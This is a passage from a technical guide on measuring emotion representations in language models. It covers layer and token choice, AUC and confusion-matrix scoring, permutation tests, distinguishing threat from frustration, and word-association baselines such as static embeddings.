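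A simple score divides each word's probability after an implied-emotion prompt by its probability after the matched neutral prompt, then takes the geometric mean of these ratios. For example, if "fear" rises from 0.001 to 0.004, "panic" from 0.001 to 0.010, and "worry" from 0.001 to 0.002, the ratios are 4, 10 and 2, and their geometric mean is the cube root of 80, about 4.3. The geometric mean limits the influence of any one word and doesn't favour longer word lists.

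But a score made of emotion words can reintroduce the keyword confound. If a prompt contains "furious", the model becomes more likely to say "furious" and "angry" later, whatever it represents about the situation. Denials cause the same problem, because a reply to "I'm not afraid" may well contain "afraid". The ban on emotion words in the prompts therefore matters even more here. Even with the ban, mentioning an urn and an untouched plate could raise the score for "grief" simply because those words often occur near it. The Tylenol templates are a better test because only the dose changes.

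A model may split longer words such as "exasperated" into several tokens, which can lower the score for frustration if its list has more of these words than the others. The tokens that Sofroniew and colleagues found for "afraid" include "trem", which could begin "tremble" or "tremendous". Words like "danger" and "threat" describe a situation rather than an emotion, so a rise in "danger" alone would show that the model recognises the danger, but not that it represents fear. Putting situation words and emotion words on separate lists would help the tester tell these apart.

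A readout in words doesn't show whose emotion it represents. Anthropic gives the example of a user who mentions a dangerous dose of medication without seeming to know the risk. In the finished model, "WARNING" and "dangerous" appeared in the readout while the model was still reading the user's message. Before the model was trained as an assistant, these words appeared only once it began to reply. So even a readout taken on the user's words may reflect the assistant's assessment rather than what the user feels.

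### Which layer to read

Sofroniew and colleagues chose a layer about two thirds of the way through the model because the early layers seemed to reflect the connotations of single words and the later ones the meaning in context. For example, when a user claimed to feel or not to feel an emotion, the early layers gave similar readings on the emotion word in both cases, so a tester who read an early layer would count "not happy" as happy. By the late layers, the reading for the negated version had dropped to almost zero.

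Reading activations two thirds of the way through the model worked well for Gemma 2 27B too. According to *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, the arrangement of the 171 vectors changed markedly around layers 22 to 26 of 46, and the logit lens began to give legible words at the same depth. The arrangement was nearly constant from layer 27 to layer 34, so the choice of layer within that range made little difference.

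The layer two thirds of the way through a model isn't always a good place to read emotion concepts. Van der Ben and colleagues measured, at each layer, how closely the main axis of the emotion vectors matched human ratings of pleasantness. In Apertus-8B, an open model with 32 layers, there was almost no match in the first half and a good one from about layer 21. In Gemma-4-E4B, which has 42 layers, the match on stories written by Apertus was best at layer 16, had almost disappeared by layer 18, and recovered only slightly near the end. A tester who read only layer 28, two thirds of the way through, might have concluded that Gemma hardly represents pleasantness.

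That conclusion would probably be wrong, because the overall arrangement of the vectors in Gemma-4-E4B stayed similar across all its layers, with a similarity of at least 0.73, where 1 means identical. This suggests the information about pleasantness was still there but no longer lay along the main axis. An axis that works at one layer may also fail at another. Even in Apertus, where the match stayed high in the late layers, the direction for pleasantness varied a lot from layer to layer. The tester should therefore derive the vectors and read the prompts at the same layer.

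Studies also differ in how they choose the layer. Wu and colleagues used a criterion unrelated to emotion: they took the layer where their autoencoder degraded the model's predictions least. This was layer 9 in Gemma 2 9B and layer 7 in Llama 3 8B, both in the first quarter of the model. Jeong chose the layer where the 21 emotion vectors were furthest apart, measured by their average cosine. The chosen layers were 25 to 58 percent of the way through the models.

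Jeong's criterion is mathematically flawed because the layer with the lowest average cosine between emotion vectors doesn't have to be the one that separates the emotions best. The vectors have had their mean subtracted, so they add up to zero. If they are also equally long, their average cosine is the same however they are arranged. For example, four vectors of equal length have an average cosine of −1/3 if they point north, east, south and west, but also if two point north and two south, which makes two pairs of emotions indistinguishable. With 21 vectors of equal length, the average is always −0.05. Jeong's measure can therefore differ between layers only because some vectors are longer than others.

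A sounder method is to choose the layer using one set of labelled texts and report results on another. If the tester tries all 46 layers on the test texts and reports the best one, the result will look better than it is.

### Which token to read

The recipe builds its vectors by averaging activations over many tokens of a story, but it reads new chat prompts at a single token, the colon before the reply. The strong results on the twelve implied-emotion messages suggest that the vectors still work at a single token. Van der Ben and colleagues instead averaged over all the tokens of each story, including the opening, while Jeong and Shu and colleagues used only the last token. Averaging reduces the effect of an ending that has little to do with the emotion, but it also weakens the signal from an emotion that only one sentence conveys.

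Looking for the token with the highest reading is riskier. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* did this with 47,274 documents that were not used to make the vectors. At least 52 percent of the 171 vectors peaked on tokens with no conceptual content of their own. Some of these peaks may be artefacts, but others may be genuine, since Tigges and colleagues had found that models collect information about sentiment at neutral tokens such as punctuation marks. In either case, the peak token is a poor guide to what a vector represents, and the surrounding passage is a better one.

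The same analysis partly addresses the keyword confound. When a document contained the name of the vector's emotion, the peak was on that word only 6.1 percent of the time. A vector that only detected that word should peak there far more often. But the model could pass information about the word to later tokens, so the word could still have caused a peak that came after it.

### Which stories to use, and other settings

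A vector can only reflect what its source texts contain. Van der Ben and colleagues had Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B each write nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, then ran both models on both collections. The second axis of the vectors correlated moderately with human ratings of arousal when the stories came from Gemma (up to 0.45 and 0.41 in the two models), but only weakly when they came from Apertus (up to 0.17 and 0.21). A tester who had only the Apertus stories might have attributed a weakness in the texts to the models.

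Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and in physical signs of arousal, but they didn't check. They point out that the difference can't come from each model reading its own stories best, because Gemma's stories gave the better result in both models. The difference could still be partly luck. With only nine stories per emotion, each story makes up a ninth of the average, and both models read the same stories, so one odd story would affect both results. The recipe uses 1,200 stories per emotion, so a single story has little effect on the average. A second collection from each writer would show whether the difference is stable.

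The formula published by van der Ben and colleagues also omits step 3, subtracting the mean over all emotions. This doesn't change their main axes, because principal component analysis itself subtracts a mean. But anyone using the vectors to read new prompts would find that all 171 share a large component, much as the threat and general negative groups did before subtraction in the worked example.

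The genre of the source texts seems to matter less, at least in Claude. Sofroniew and colleagues also derived vectors from dialogues, using the speaker's emotion, and these gave similar readings to the story-based vectors on the implied-emotion messages. On average, one set accounted for 66 percent of the variation in the other.

Jeong's comparison of small models shows that such vectors can be very sensitive to technical settings. Jeong derived vectors for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B from texts the models wrote themselves, then compared how different versions of the procedure arranged the emotions. The versions differed in eight settings, including the number of prompts, the token, the layer, the chat format and the way of subtracting the mean. Their arrangements were almost uncorrelated (0.02 to 0.03). This figure covers all eight settings together, so it doesn't show which had the largest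 effect.

Numerical precision also affected the results. Researchers often store a model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 to save memory. With everything else the same, the arrangements at the two precisions had a correlation of 0.53 in Llama and only 0.22 in Mistral. Going above 16 bits seems to make little difference. In a spot check on Gemma 2 27B, vectors computed in a 16-bit format called bfloat16 had cosines of at least 0.9998 with those computed in 32 bits. The other common 16-bit format produced invalid values in that model, so a tester should check for these before averaging.

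Some models are hard to compare with others. In the base version of Gemma 3 1B, activations for different texts point in almost the same direction, with an anisotropy of 0.997, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction. Its arrangement of emotions had a correlation of only about 0.20 with that of every other model, regardless of family. Jeong treats such results as unreliable when anisotropy is above 0.95, because the differences between emotions are then tiny compared with what all activations share. Rescaling the similarities doesn't help, because multiplying them by a positive constant or adding a constant leaves the correlation unchanged. The low correlation might also mean that this very small model organises emotions differently, and the method can't distinguish between these explanations.

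Jeong applied the same procedure and texts to every model and found that five other model families arranged the 21 emotions in much the same way, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92. This agreement is far higher than the agreement between two procedures on a single model. A researcher should therefore run two models through the same procedure before concluding from two published studies that they represent emotions differently.

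## Scoring the result and telling the emotions apart

Once the tester has chosen the vectors, a layer and a token, every text has one number for each emotion. The tester can use those numbers to judge whether the text implies any emotion, and which emotion it implies. A model can do very well on the first task and badly on the second, so a single score can hide the failure that matters most for the four groups, which is confusing threat with frustration.

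### An AUC for each question

For the first question, a single AUC compares the emotional texts with the neutral ones.

Testing whether a detector can tell emotions apart takes several comparisons. The usual method computes an AUC for each group of texts against all the others combined, then averages these AUCs. If the groups are equally large, the AUC for threat is the average of its AUCs against each of the other groups. Suppose the threat score separates threat texts perfectly from positive and general negative ones, but ranks threat and frustration texts in random order. Its AUC is (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or 0.83. If the frustration score has the same weakness and the other two scores are perfect, the average over the four groups is 0.92, even though the detector separates threat from frustration no better than chance.

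Such a failure is even harder to see with more emotions. Eight emotions form 28 pairs, so each pair that the detector confuses completely lowers the average AUC by only 1/56, or about 0.018. A tester should therefore also report the AUC for each pair, which means only six values for four groups.

### A confusion matrix for the four groups

A confusion matrix shows which groups the detector mistakes for which others. Each row is a true group, and each column is the group the detector chose. The example below uses invented numbers for a detector tested on 50 held-out texts per group. The last column compares each group with neutral texts on the same topics.

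| True group | Chose positive | Chose general negative | Chose threat | Chose frustration | AUC against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 47 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| General negative | 1 | 43 | 3 | 3 | 0.97 |
| Threat | 0 | 4 | 24 | 22 | 0.97 |
| Frustration | 1 | 3 | 23 | 23 | 0.96 |

The detector easily separates all four groups from neutral texts. It labels 137 of the 200 texts correctly, or 68.5 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Even for threat, it gets 24 of 50 right, almost twice what guessing would give. But of the 92 threat and frustration texts it labels as either threat or frustration, only 47 have the right label, no better than a coin toss. If the tester merges those two groups, accuracy rises to 91 percent. This detector has learned three groups: pleasant, unpleasant and settled, and unpleasant and unsettled.

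A lopsided matrix can have a less serious cause. If the detector had labelled nearly all the texts in both groups as threat, its threat scores might just be high on every text, as the "loving" scores were on Anthropic's twelve messages. Adding a constant to the frustration score could then correct the matrix. To check, the tester can subtract the frustration score from the threat score and compute the AUC, which measures how well the difference ranks threat texts above frustration texts. Adding a constant to either score doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't change the AUC.

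### Ruling out chance

With few texts, a detector can get a good AUC by luck. A permutation test measures how likely that is. The tester shuffles the emotion labels, repeats the whole procedure, including any training of probes, and records the AUC. After N shuffles, of which b did at least as well as the real labels, the p-value is:

p = (b + 1) / (N + 1)

If 4 of 999 shuffles match or beat the real labels, p is 0.005.

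The tester should shuffle labels only among texts on the same topic. Suppose most threat texts are about burglary and most frustration texts are about queues. Shuffling labels across all the texts breaks their link to topic as well as to emotion, so a detector that responds only to burglary will score much better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones and get a tiny p-value. If labels are shuffled only within topics, the burglary texts have the same number of threat labels in every shuffle, and this detector scores about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. The disadvantage is that fewer arrangements are possible, which limits how low the p-value can go. With four topics, and one threat text and one frustration text on each, there are only 16 arrangements, so p can't be lower than 1/16.

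Testing many layers makes at least one false positive more likely. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 88 percent. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5 percent. Holm's correction accounts for this by sorting the m p-values, comparing the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

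In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) removed emotion directions from the activations of two small Qwen models and measured how much accuracy the models lost. They made eight comparisons and corrected for multiple comparisons. One loss on film reviews had a 95 percent interval from 0.12 to 1.09 percentage points, which excludes zero, but its p-value after correction was 0.11, so it was no longer significant. A permutation test can correct for choosing the best of several layers. The tester records the best layer's score in each shuffle and compares the best real score with those scores.

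All these methods can still mislead if the tester treats related texts as independent. Twenty texts from one template share most of their wording, so a probe that gets one right will probably get the others right too. If n texts come in batches of m, and scores within a batch have a correlation of ρ, the texts are worth roughly this many independent ones:

n′ = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 200 texts from ten templates and a correlation of 0.3 between texts from the same template, the effective sample size n′ is only 30. An interval that assumes 200 independent texts would be about 2.6 times too narrow. Texts that share a topic cause the same problem. The tester should hold out whole templates or topics, and resample them as units when computing the interval.

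### Keeman's probes

Keeman tested both questions on six models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. One set of texts had 96 emotional scenes without emotion words, twelve for each of Plutchik's eight emotions, and 96 neutral scenes. The other had 80 texts from crowd-enVENT that do contain emotion words. Each prompt began with two worked examples that used emotion words. Without these examples, the instruction-tuned 1B model told the eight emotions apart slightly better (0.938 compared with 0.934), so the examples can't explain its score.

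| Model | Emotional or neutral | Eight emotions, with emotion words | Eight emotions, without | Trained with words, tested without | Trained without words, tested with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, tuned | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 | 0.924 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.961 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.950 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 | 0.947 |
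| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 | 0.956 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 | 0.958 |

All values are AUCs at the best layer. For the tuned Gemma model, the value for emotional versus neutral is 1.000 in one of Keeman's tables and 0.999 in two others.

The probes separated emotional from neutral scenes almost perfectly in every model, within the first 9 to 38 percent of the layers. Scores this high can't rank the models, since the smallest ties with the largest. Even if all 96 emotional scenes were independent and none failed, the true failure rate could still be about 3 percent. In the tuned Llama 3 8B, the probe reached the maximum score by layer 3 of 32, so it may be detecting a simple difference between the two sets of texts. Scenes of moderate intensity would be a harder test.

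Without emotion words, the AUC for telling the eight emotions apart fell by 4.6 to 6.6 percent in the 1B models and by 1.1 to 1.9 percent in the larger ones. Keeman concludes that the models use two separable mechanisms, "affect reception", which detects that something emotional is happening, and "emotion categorization", which depends partly on keywords. However, a single, slightly noisy representation could also give a perfect result on an easy two-way task and a lower one on a harder eight-way task. Keeman offers patching and knockout experiments as further evidence for two mechanisms.

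The drop may not be due only to the missing emotion words. The crowd-enVENT texts are personal accounts by many people, while one psychologist wrote all the scenes. Adding an emotion word to each scene and changing nothing else would give a cleaner comparison.

Keeman published no confusion matrix, so we can't tell which emotions the probes confused. If the eight-way AUC is the usual average over all 28 pairs of emotions, one completely confused pair (AUC 0.5) would lower an otherwise perfect score to 0.982, about what the tuned Llama 3 8B achieved. Even the highest score, 0.989, could include one pair with an AUC of only 0.69. The tuned 1B model's score could include almost four completely confused pairs. Terror and rage are the pair closest to threat and frustration, and these averages don't show how well the probes separated them.

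The cross-validation may also have made the eight-way task too easy. Keeman divided the texts into five parts, balanced by emotion but apparently not by topic. Each emotion has four scenes on each of three topics, so when a scene about bereavement was held out, the training set usually contained two or three others, all labelled grief. A probe that recognised bereavement would label the scene correctly. Holding out a whole topic would have prevented this.

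The statistics for the drop are also rough. Keeman found it significant in 12 of 18 comparisons but doesn't mention correcting for multiple comparisons, and one published interval for an AUC extends to 1.003, even though an AUC can't exceed 1.

Since one psychologist wrote all the scenes, a probe could also learn that psychologist's habits and do well on held-out scenes because of them. In the transfer tests, however, probes trained only on the crowd's texts scored between 0.81 and 0.94 on the psychologist's scenes, which contained no emotion words. This is probably the most convincing result in the study, because neither the psychologist's habits nor emotion words in the test scenes can explain it.

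Transfer in the other direction worked better. Keeman interprets this as a sign that the scenes without emotion words yield a purer emotion signal, but the crowd's texts are easier to classify. A fairer measure is how far a probe scores below one trained on the same kind of text as the test set. For the tuned Llama 3 8B, that gap is 5.6 points in one direction and 5.0 in the other, so most of the asymmetry disappears. In the tuned 1B model, some of it remains (12.4 and 7.5 points).

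The geometric results are much weaker. The test of emotion against topic described earlier was underpowered. Keeman also checked whether activations clustered more by emotion or by the set a text came from. In four of the six models they clustered more by set, though all the clusters were weak. Only the tuned Llama 3 8B showed a large difference in average cosine similarity between pairs of texts from the two sets that shared an emotion (0.887) and pairs that didn't (0.780). For two of the base models, Keeman's tables give conflicting values for this difference. Keeman calls this part of the paper exploratory.

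### The valence axis

Researchers can see how a model arranges emotions by finding the principal components of the emotion vectors and comparing each emotion's position on the first component with human ratings of pleasantness.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the correlation is 0.81. Van der Ben and colleagues found 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, and *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* found 0.72 in Gemma 2 27B. These numbers don't show that one model represents valence better than another. Van der Ben and colleagues' figures are the highest across all layers, while the other two come from a layer fixed by its depth. The correlation for Gemma 2 27B is based on only 45 emotions, and its 95 percent interval, 0.54 to 0.85, includes all the other values. That correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance, though, since none of 5,000 random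 shuffles of the labels matched it.

The second component correlates with arousal, at 0.66 in Claude and 0.67 in Gemma 2 27B. But the Gemma correlation disappeared when the analysis used only the 45 rated emotions instead of all 171, and its sign kept changing until layer 27 of 46. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* therefore doesn't count arousal as replicated.

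Valence is easy to find, even with little data. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) averaged the activations for about 50 short paragraphs in each of nine categories (eight emotions and neutral), then took the first component of the nine averages. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, this direction separated positive from negative film-review sentences with an AUC of 0.772, compared with 0.828 for a probe trained on 6,920 labelled sentences. Khan and colleagues derived eight emotion directions from comments labelled by emotion. Using only a tweet's readings on those directions, a classifier labelled tweets as positive or negative with 89 to 91 percent accuracy.

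A strong valence axis makes the first test easy to pass but provides almost no information about the second. Suppose that on this axis neutral texts average 0, threat and frustration texts both average −1, and each group has a standard deviation of 0.3. Threat and frustration then each have an AUC of 0.99 against neutral, but only 0.5 against each other.

Adding arousal may not help much. On a map of the first two components in Gemma 2 27B, "nervous" and "annoyed" are in the same corner, among the unpleasant, activated emotions. But these two components explain only 40 percent of the variation between the vectors, so the other 60 percent could still separate threat from frustration.

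There are some signs that it does. When *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* sorted the full vectors into ten clusters, one cluster centred on fear and another on anger, and both were among the three that best matched Claude's. Many emotions changed clusters when the algorithm started from a different random point, but these two clusters were fairly stable. The five tokens that the "afraid" vector makes least likely include "exasperated" and "frustrated", but this is only a hint, because the other three are "eyebrow", "baffled" and "understood", and the study doesn't interpret any of them.

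The first component can reflect something other than valence. When Radwan applied the same method to brain recordings of people watching emotional videos, joy and fear fell on the same side of the first component, which suggests that it reflected arousal. It detected pleasantness at close to chance, with an AUC of 0.512. Testers should therefore compare the first component with human ratings before calling it valence.

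### Telling threat from frustration

The most direct comparison is the AUC for threat texts against frustration texts on held-out topics. But if the threat texts are more unpleasant, a detector that only tracks valence will also score well. To prevent this, the tester can have readers rate each text for unpleasantness and intensity, then choose threat and frustration texts with similar ratings.

Another option is to remove a valence direction from the activations, just as Anthropic's recipe removes the neutral components from its vectors, and compute the AUC again. If it stays high, valence along that direction wasn't the only difference. A direction from grief to joy would be safer to remove than the first component. In Gemma 2 27B, "terrified", "hysterical" and "frightened" are at the unpleasant end of that component, so removing it could also remove some of what distinguishes threat.

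A stronger design varies the threat and the obstacle separately, as in the earlier versions of Ana's scene. With the train moving, the threat score should be higher when the gate closes in twenty minutes than when her flight leaves in four hours. With four hours to spare, the frustration score should be higher when the train has stopped than when it is moving. The twenty-minute versions don't work for the second comparison, because stopping the train also raises the threat by making Ana more likely to miss her flight. If the scores measured only unpleasantness, both would rise in both comparisons. If each score rises only in its own comparison across many scenes, the model distinguishes the two groups of emotions.

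Searches up to October 2026 found no published study that scores positive, general negative, threat and frustration texts against one another, whether with probes, emotion vectors or the Jacobian lens. The eight-way tests by Keeman and by Khan and colleagues come closest, but both include anger rather than frustration. A small experiment in the forum post *does gpt 2 have a fear direction* used scenes such as a parking garage at midnight and the edge of a rooftop. The post does not establish whether the resulting vector tracks fear, arousal or threat in general.

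The Jacobian lens could help with a direct test. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) describes two ways of using it to read a direction instead of a text. One ranks every token in the vocabulary by how well it matches the direction, and the other approximates the direction as a sum of a few token directions. A tester could subtract a frustration vector from a threat vector and read the result with either method. Words like "fear" at one end and "annoyed" at the other would support the view that the vectors differ as intended, though this wouldn't replace scoring texts.

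### Other datasets and images

Testing on texts from another source is a good check on any of these scores. Khan and colleagues derived their emotion directions from 7,417 comments in GoEmotions, a large labelled dataset. On 712 other comments, they scored each of seven emotions against the other six and got average AUCs of 0.876 and 0.896 in the two models. They also used those comments, along with 490 texts from a second dataset, EmpatheticDialogues, to choose the layer, so neither dataset provides an independent test. GoEmotions is also one of the datasets that Keeman criticises for containing explicit emotion words.

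In the same study, removing the main direction of variation in neutral comments from the vectors raised the AUC on GoEmotions, averaged over all layers, from about 0.61 in both Qwen models to 0.88 and 0.89. At the chosen layers, that one direction accounted for over 99 percent of the variation in neutral text, so differences along it probably hid those between emotions. A tester who skipped this cleaning step might have concluded that the Qwen models barely represent emotion concepts. In Claude, the same step made little difference.

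*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* tested whether the arrangement of its emotion vectors carried over to 723 documents written for other purposes. For every pair of emotions, it measured the correlation between their readings across tokens and compared this with the cosine between their vectors. The two measures matched closely, with a correlation of 0.907. But much of this match follows from the mathematics, because if the activations were random numbers spread evenly in all directions, the correlation between two vectors' readings would equal their cosine. The result is therefore weak evidence that the documents contain emotions arranged in the same way.

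Images provide a different kind of check because a photograph of a face usually contains no words. Radwan built a valence axis for an image model from about 50 pictures per emotion, and its readings had a correlation of 0.64 with human ratings of 11,811 images. Radwan also reports that a classifier trained only on text scores works on images, with an AUC of 0.961. This isn't really transfer, because the classifier receives only the image's position on the image model's own valence axis and can only stretch, shift or flip that scale. Stretching and shifting don't change the AUC, and flipping turns it into one minus its value, so the high AUC comes from the image axis.

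In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared emotion vectors derived from text with those derived from images, within each of three models that accept both. They derived the vectors for Ekman's six emotions from three collections of stories, two collections of face photographs, and artificial portraits and scenes. The text and image vectors for the same emotion had cosines of only 0.15 to 0.31, which is higher than unrelated directions would usually have but far from a match.

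The team then tested whether the two sets of vectors at least had the same arrangement. They found the rotation that best aligned the text and image vectors for five emotions, applied it to the sixth emotion's vector from one set, and measured the cosine between the result and that emotion's vector in the other set. For one collection of photographs, AffectNet, and for the artificial images, the cosine was 0.29 to 0.53, and all 27 comparisons clearly beat a permutation control. The control matters because each vector is measured from the average of all six emotions, so the other five vectors already contain information about the sixth unless the team recalculated the average without it.

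The other collection of photographs, RAF-DB, gave much weaker results, with cosines of 0.08 to 0.21, and only four of nine comparisons clearly beat the control. Fear was also closer to anger in the RAF-DB vectors, whereas in those from AffectNet and the other sources it was more often near surprise. In general, the source affected the arrangement of the emotions more than the model did. When two models used the same source, their arrangements had a median similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.66 for the same model with two sources. If a tester finds fear close to anger in a model, the texts or pictures used to derive the vectors may therefore be the cause, and repeating the test with a second source would help check this.

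## Checking whether word associations explain the result

Stories written without emotion words can still contain words associated with an emotion. Stories about grief, for example, tend to mention funerals, hospitals and old photographs. These words often occur near "grief" in ordinary text, so a method based only on which words occur together might identify the grief stories without using the events they describe. Barenholtz raises this objection to several well-known claims about what language models represent. To test it, he reran the published analyses with fixed word vectors in place of a model's activations.

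### The same recipe without a language model

A static word embedding gives each word one list of numbers, computed once from the company the word keeps in a large body of text. Barenholtz used three public sets with 300 numbers per word: GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText. To represent a text of n words, he averaged the vectors g of its words:

s = [g(1) + … + g(n)] / n

This average ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same vector. It also ignores context, so "sharp" has the same vector whether it describes a pain or a suit.

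The rest of the procedure closely followed Anthropic's. Barenholtz applied it to the 709 Qwen stories described earlier, which cover twelve emotions, and kept the 188 stories on 25 of the topics for scoring. He also built a second set of vectors without using any stories. For each emotion, he took the static vector for its name and subtracted the average vector of the other eleven names.

| Embedding | AUC, vectors from stories | AUC, vectors from names | Accuracy, from stories | Accuracy, from names |
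|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.84 | 0.75 | 41.5% | 27.7% |
| Word2Vec | 0.87 | 0.78 | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| fastText | 0.88 | 0.80 | 51.1% | 31.4% |

Each AUC is an average over the twelve emotions, with each emotion compared with the other eleven. Accuracy is how often the highest-scoring emotion was the right one. Guessing uniformly at random would be right 8.3 percent of the time, and always choosing the most frequent emotion would be right 11.2 percent of the time.

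The word vectors must be detecting more than pleasantness. A detector that could only separate pleasant stories from unpleasant ones, and picked an emotion at random within each group, would be right for 2/12 of the stories, or 17 percent, if every emotion had the same number of stories. With each emotion weighted equally, the story-based vectors were right 44 to 54 percent of the time. But these averages don't show how well the vectors separate any two similar emotions.

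The emotion names alone account for at least three quarters of the AUC above chance, but only a little over half of the accuracy above chance. Knowing which words occur near "desperate" is therefore enough to identify many desperate stories. The stories add information that could be about the emotion or about Qwen's writing habits.

To check that the result didn't depend on stories written to satisfy a ban, Barenholtz repeated the test on GoEmotions, the collection of Reddit comments that people labelled with 27 emotions. The average AUC was 0.79 to 0.82. He then removed every comment containing one of 244 emotion words, about a quarter of the collection, and the AUC fell by only about 0.01, so most of the signal doesn't come from those words. But the list consisted of the labels, their dictionary synonyms and related forms, so the remaining comments may still have expressed emotion openly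 in other ways, such as swearing, which makes the stories the better test of implied emotion.

### Pain sentences

The pain study allows a direct comparison between word vectors and language models because Barenholtz had the original sentences and the models' scores. On held-out sentences, averaged word vectors separated pain from the controls with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the 25 language models. An independent review reached at most 0.73 using surface features such as keywords, and concluded that the separation wasn't lexical. The word vectors close about half of the gap between 0.73 and the language models' scores, so a failed keyword test is weak evidence against a lexical explanation.

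The language models' remaining advantage over the word vectors is larger than it looks. Tagliabue and colleagues report a median held-out AUC of 0.98 for the language models, which means the models rank about 2 in 100 pairs of sentences wrongly, compared with 12 to 15 in 100 for the word vectors. The word vectors also separate pain from intense pleasant experiences poorly, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.71, so part of what they detect may be intensity.

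Pain and fear also overlap about as much in static word embeddings as in the language models. With neutral sentences as the common baseline, the cosine between them is 0.54 to 0.61 in the embeddings and 0.58 in the language models.

In the third version of their paper, from October 2026, Tagliabue and colleagues ran their own test with static embeddings and got much the same AUC, 0.84 to 0.88. They point out that the embeddings didn't reproduce other results. In the language models, conversations in which the user mistreats the model scored 1.03 standard deviations higher on the pain direction than conversations in which the user is suffering. In the four embeddings they tried, the difference ranged from −0.44 to 0.30. They conclude that statistical correlations between words can't account for the difference in the language models. That goes too far, because averaged static vectors are a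 weak model of word associations. A model of how associations change with the surrounding words might reproduce more of the difference.

### What the objection establishes

Barenholtz's results show that fixed word associations can produce a good score on held-out topics, even when the stories never name the emotion. A good score therefore isn't enough to show that a language model represents an emotion concept.

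These results don't show that Claude lacks emotion concepts. The stories came from a small Qwen model, not from Claude, and Barenholtz calls this part of his study a conceptual replication. Qwen may rely more on stock phrases, which would make its stories easier for word vectors. But Barenholtz used only one story per emotion and topic, while Anthropic used twelve, and more stories would probably have improved the vectors. He also didn't score any language model on these stories, so we don't know how far a model would exceed 0.88.

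Even a tie wouldn't show that the model is only matching words. A reader who understands the scene with the urn and the untouched plate will call it grief, and so will a program that has learned that urns go with grief. To find out which method a model uses, a tester needs texts on which the two methods give different answers.

A static vector for "grief" can't represent who is grieving or whether the loss happened, because averaging discards how the words fit together. It does connect funerals, divorces and lost careers, so someone could call it a simple concept. But if a model's emotion vectors had the same limits, calling them emotion concepts would be misleading.

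The most important evidence that the baseline doesn't explain comes from the numerical templates, where only a dose or a number of hours changes, and from the causal tests. In one causal test, Khan and colleagues found that removing emotion directions made two Qwen models worse at classifying tweets than removing random directions that changed the activations by the same amount. Word vectors can't reproduce this result because it depends on how a model uses its activations. But the model could still be using a representation of word associations.

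*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives an example of such associations inside a language model. It looked for the features in a Llama model that responded most strongly to texts about particular emotions. The feature that responded most to excitement promoted words like "festival", "concert" and "camping", and the one for confusion promoted "street" and "sidewalk". Both seem to represent scenery. A tester who looked only at how strongly they responded would have named them after emotions.

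### The model's input layer as a baseline

A language model looks up a fixed vector, called an input embedding, for each token before its first layer. Averaging these vectors over a text gives another baseline without context. This baseline uses the model's own vocabulary and training, so it is useful for measuring what the layers add.

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, trained probes on the input embeddings and every layer of Llama 3.2 3B. They used 4,000 short descriptions of situations, 400 for each of ten emotions, and held out a fifth for testing. Accuracy on the held-out texts rose from the input embeddings to a peak of 63.6 percent at layer 11. A classifier that counts words, giving more weight to rarer ones, reached 54.6 percent, and chance was 10 percent.

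Layer 11 was nine points more accurate than the word count, a difference of roughly 72 of the 800 held-out texts. Counting words gave 83 percent of layer 11's accuracy above chance. Some descriptions name the emotion or come close to it ("I was scared when I saw a mountain lion"), which helps the word count. The baselines should do worse on prompts that only imply the emotion, and the margin might be larger.

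Much of the arrangement of emotions is also present before the first layer. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* derived all 171 emotion vectors from Gemma 2 27B's input embeddings, using the same stories. Their arrangement had a similarity of 0.88 to the one at layer 31. Their main axis correlated at 0.48 with human ratings of valence (pleasantness), compared with 0.72 at layer 31. Finding a valence axis is therefore only weak evidence that a model has interpreted the stories.

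The correlation between arousal and the second axis rose from 0.18 in the input embeddings to 0.67 at layer 31. The study concludes that the network has to construct its own representation of arousal. But this comparison covers only one axis, and in Gemma's early layers arousal aligned better with the first or third. Earlier research has also recovered human ratings of arousal from static word vectors. A probe trained to predict arousal from all the input embeddings would be a fairer test.

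### Running the baselines

For implied-emotion prompts, a tester can run the baselines as follows:

1. Fix the texts and the held-out topics first, and use the same ones for every method.
2. Count words. Use an emotion lexicon, and also train a classifier on the word counts of the training texts, because a lexicon contains only the words its makers thought of.
3. Average static word vectors over each text and apply the full recipe, including the subtraction and the neutral dialogues. Try at least two embeddings, and include vectors made from the emotion names alone.
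4. Do the same with the model's input embeddings, averaged over the whole text. Reading them only at the last token would be useless if every prompt ends in the same colon, because the vector would always be the same.
5. Score the model's activations, and report the difference from the best baseline for every pair of groups. To get an interval for this difference, resample whole topics and recompute both scores each time.

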